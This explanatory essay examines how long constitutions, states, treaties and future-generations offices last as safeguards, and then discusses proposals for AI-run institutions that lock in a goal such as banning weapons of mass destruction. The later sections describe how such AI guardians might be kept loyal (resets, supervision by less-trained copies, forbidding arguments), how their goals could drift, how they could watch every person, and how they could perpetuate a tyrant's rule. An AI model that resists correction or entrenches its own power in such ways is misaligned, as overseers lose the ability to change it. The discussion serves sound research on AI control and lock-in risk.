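A constitution can outlast the safeguards in it. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their term limits relaxed by amendment, while the constitutions stayed in force. A safeguard can also outlast the constitution that created it, because new constitutions often copy a good deal from old ones. The lifespans of constitutions are therefore only a rough guide to how long, say, a ban on making smallpox virus would last.

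### How long states last

A new constitution usually leaves the state in place, along with its army, laboratories and files. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, applied survival analysis to a database of 324 premodern states and compared the results with those from another database of 291. The average lifespan was about 200 years, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

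In the larger databases, a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then levelled off, which is why a few states have lasted for millennia. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) points out. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that age made no difference, with a state as likely to end in its tenth year as in its hundredth.

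Scheffer and colleagues suspect that inequality, environmental damage or growing complexity gradually makes states less able to recover from a drought or an invasion, but their data cannot show which of these matters most. The University of Exeter reports that some societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves.

As a rough illustration, a steady risk of 1 in 200 a year gives a state a 37% chance of lasting 200 years and a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000. Modern states may do better or worse. The dates are also less exact than they look. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that they follow common expert opinion, because historians rarely define what ends a state. Rome's change from republic to empire counts as an end, and so does a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne, though many officials could have kept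 their jobs through either.

Guards sometimes stay at their posts after their state ends. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, after 69 years, and left nuclear weapons in four of the new countries. Soldiers mostly kept guarding them, and by the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia, with the United States paying for part of the work. Control of nuclear material was weaker. In 1992 an engineer at a research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before police caught him by chance. He took it in small amounts so that the losses stayed within what the institute's accounts allowed.

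### A few bad years

Short periods without guards can outweigh long periods of careful work. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that guardians control a dangerous technology for 50 years at a time, and that after each collapse it takes five years to replace them. The hazard is 0.01% a year with guardians and 1% a year without. The cumulative risk over one 55-year cycle is

$$50 \times 0.0001 + 5 \times 0.01 = 0.055,$$

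which is an average of 0.1% a year. The five unguarded years account for 91% of it.

| Change to the example | Average hazard per year | Chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.1% | 37% |
| Guardians halve the hazard while on duty | 0.095% | 38% |
| Guardians remove the hazard entirely while on duty | 0.091% | 40% |
| Guardians last 100 years instead of 50 | 0.057% | 56% |
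| Gaps last one year instead of five | 0.029% | 74% |
| The hazard without guardians is 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.018% | 83% |

Replacing ordinary guardians quickly would double the odds, far more than making them perfect, which would barely help. An inspectorate with spare money might therefore do more good by training possible successors and keeping copies of its records abroad than by adding inspections. It would be better still to make the technology less dangerous when nobody is watching, for example by burying waste or destroying stocks of a pathogen.

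A second institution could also cover the gaps. If two bodies each fail for 5 years in every 55, independently of each other, both fail at once in only one year in 121. The average hazard falls to 0.018%, as in the last row. But a war could topple both at once and give more people a reason to use the weapon. Elkins and colleagues found that defeat in war and coups make a constitution more likely to end, so gaps probably come more often in years that are already dangerous.

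### Treaties without an end date

Governments can avoid one kind of gap by leaving the expiry date out of a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Their five-yearly reviews ended without an agreed final document in 2015 and 2022, but the treaty stayed in force, whereas New START, which had an end date, lapsed.

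A treaty of unlimited duration still allows members to leave. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. No other member had left as of 2025. That is one withdrawal in fewer than 10,000 country-years of membership, or a little over 0.01% a year, a far better record than constitutions have. However, most members had no plans to build a bomb, so they gave up little by staying. India, Pakistan and Israel, which did build one, never joined.

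The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no end date, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until the 1990s. Negotiators worked for years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

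The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force without a gap for half a century, but for much of that time one member ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the others could not prove it. So a treaty can stay in force without the institutional constancy that La Porte and Keller look for. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is stronger in this respect because IAEA inspectors check on its members.

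### Offices for future generations

Several parliaments have appointed an official to look after the interests of future generations. These officials' experience shows what happens when such an office obstructs a government with more immediate concerns, though none of them oversees a dangerous technology.

| Country | Start | What the office could do | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel | 2001 | Demand information and ask for time to comment on bills, which could delay them | Parliament appointed nobody after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and abolished the post in 2010 |
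| Hungary | 2008 | Investigate complaints and challenge decisions that harmed the environment | In 2012 the office lost its independence and became part of a general ombudsman's office |
| Wales | 2016 | Advise public bodies and review their decisions, without power to overrule them | A second commissioner took over in 2023 |

The Israeli office worked as designed for only about five years, and the Hungarian office for about four. The Hungarian office lost its independence when a new constitution took effect, even though that constitution mentions future generations. A deputy ombudsman now does its work with weaker powers.

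The office with the least power to obstruct has lasted longest, which fits the theory that leaders remove rules that get in their way. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Wales may simply have had friendlier governments. Still, the designers of such offices must choose between a commissioner who can only give advice, and may survive because ministers can ignore it, and one who can stop a project, which gives ministers a reason to abolish the post.

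### Handing the job to AI

All these arrangements rely on people, who die, change their minds and lose elections. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove that weakness. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think it would make it possible to build an institution that pursues a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The goal could be almost anything, including a ban on weapons of mass destruction. They claim only that this is feasible, and do not predict or recommend it.

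The institution would first need a precise record of its goal. Cases eventually arise that the drafters of a written rule never thought of, so Finnveden and colleagues would store a whole artificial mind that had discussed the rule with its founders at length. When a new case came up, AI officials could start a fresh copy of that mind and ask it for a ruling.

Computers can protect such a record from random damage by keeping several copies and going with the majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of an error in a given place, the majority is wrong about 1 time in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five and 1 in 80 million with nine. Computers can also correct errors while a program runs, with a manageable amount of extra work. A calculation that would take $w$ steps without error correction takes about $w \log w$ steps with it, so lengthening the calculation from $10^{15}$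 steps to $10^{21}$ raises the extra work per step by only 40%. The effort has to grow with the time horizon, but as slowly as in the version of the hard-drive example that needs the least effort.

Storing an AI system perfectly does not guarantee that it will stay loyal once it is working, because what it learns might change its goals. An AI that inspects laboratories, for example, has to learn new biology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. For important decisions, the institution could give many fresh copies different summaries of the facts and check whether they reached the same answer. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could forbid them to consider it, and in the extreme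 case it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

Finally, the institution needs protection from outsiders. Copies of the AI around the world would survive any local disaster, and an AI with its own power supply would not need sunlight or harvests after an asteroid impact. Human opponents are a greater threat, so Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then, if necessary, assign an AI to watch each person. They estimate that renting as much computing power as a human brain has cost roughly $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people would have cost about seven times the world's output, but a thousandfold fall in price would bring it below 1%.

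Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, but are less sure that AI can be made loyal and kept loyal. They note that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do, because without competitors it could use human-level systems and test them slowly. Companies are still far from solving even that version, as OpenAI's pause in September 2026 showed.

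### From ten years to for ever

The philosopher William MacAskill takes up this proposal in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and adds that it might work without a world government. Two countries could build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty between them, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to verify this. Leaving such a treaty would be much harder than giving three months' notice, because a government's own forces would not help it break the treaty.

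MacAskill also argues that the institution need not be permanent from the start. A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

He does not attach probabilities to the stages, but the institution's chance of lasting depends heavily on them. Suppose each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and carries a 5% risk of failure. The institution then has a 60% chance of surviving ten stages, which together last more than 10,000 years. Its yearly risk keeps falling, but too slowly for it to last for ever. If the risk per stage also halves each time, to 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, the risks add up to 10%, and the chance of lasting for ever is about 90%. That requires each generation of the institution to leave a successor that is less likely to fail over its whole term, even though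 that term is twice as long.

Sceptics can reply that every earlier attempt at permanence failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. MacAskill, like Finnveden and colleagues, answers that these attempts usually failed because of foreign enemies, rebellion, new technology or the deaths of leaders, and that a dominant institution run by AI could prevent all of them. The argument is weakest for leaders' deaths, because an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that the average dictator would keep power only about four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so the case depends mainly on whether loyal AI could deal with rivals and rebels.

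### Preserving the wrong thing

If an institution's founders misunderstood the danger or wrote a cruel rule, the copies and majority votes that protect it from change would also preserve that mistake. Human institutions at least get new members. MacAskill mentions physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work the same way, and restoring a guardian to its original state before every major decision would prevent it.

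Tyranny is the gravest version of this problem. MacAskill imagines Stalin staffing the army, the police and the Politburo with AI copies of himself that could keep his regime going indefinitely. He thinks people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. The same tools would work for them as for a well-meaning founder. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a stable institution with badly chosen values would itself be an existential risk.

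Even a well-meaning AI guardian adds risks. Majority voting among identical copies cannot correct an error that they all make, such as all nine misreading the same order. Finnveden and colleagues say hacking is their main uncertainty about outside attack, and that it might do more damage in a world with one central power. They also warn that constantly resetting and testing AI systems could be a serious moral wrong if those systems can suffer.

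Whether to build the guardian now depends on how the risk of building it compares with the risk of waiting. Suppose switching it on carries a one-time 5% risk of permanent disaster, then removes all other risk. Human guardians with gaps, as in the earlier example, would accumulate the same total risk in about 51 years, so a society that looks ahead several centuries might accept the 5%. But waiting 20 years for a better design would add only about 2%, which would be worthwhile if the delay cut the one-time risk to below about 3%. Waiting is therefore the better choice as long as the design is improving and human guardians are doing a tolerable job.

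A lasting institution must also deal with dangers that its founders did not foresee. Its rules may reflect the technology of their time, as in Germany's constitution of 1871, which devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. A guardian built in 1980 to keep smallpox from returning, with a strict list of duties, might still be watching two freezers of stored virus while laboratories learned to make poxviruses from ordered DNA. A stored mind could do better because it could learn about the new method and consider what its founders would have wanted, but learning might also make its goals drift. Halting all technology would avoid this dilemma, but it would also give up new defences and leave existing dangers in place.

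### Narrow jobs and regular reviews

A guardian with one narrow task would do less harm if its founders had made a mistake. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI whose job is to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction would not have to share its founders' views on every question, or even settle every borderline case as they would. It would have to stop flagrant violations without interfering in ordinary life, so everything else, from taxes to religion, could go on changing.

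This only partly solves the problem. To stop a determined government from using a weapon, the guardian would need information about that government and enough force to overrule it. Founders can write a narrow mandate, but the power to enforce it would be just as useful for other purposes. MacAskill's treaty arrangement is safer in one way, because no separate guardian would hold that power. Each country's own forces would refuse to break the agreement but otherwise follow their government's orders.

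Regular review would let people correct the mandate. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as a democratic vote. Flexible constitutions have tended to last longer, so allowing such change might make the guardian more durable as well as less dangerous. An AI could also protect the vote by refusing orders to cancel it.

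Reviews carry a risk too, since voters or a skilled demagogue could abolish a guardian that was working well. If reviews took place every 50 years and each had a 1% chance of this mistake, the guardian would have an 82% chance of surviving all 20 reviews in a millennium. Still, people may be able to build a new guardian after abolishing a good one, whereas a flawed guardian that nobody can change would remain permanently.

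A review can end in deadlock, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's did in 2015 and 2022. By refusing to agree, a minority can then create a gap in protection if the guardian's powers lapse by default, or keep a bad guardian in place if they continue. The founders could set different defaults for different powers. A ban on making a pathogen might stay in force unless a large majority repealed it, while permission to search people's homes for that pathogen would expire unless a majority renewed it.
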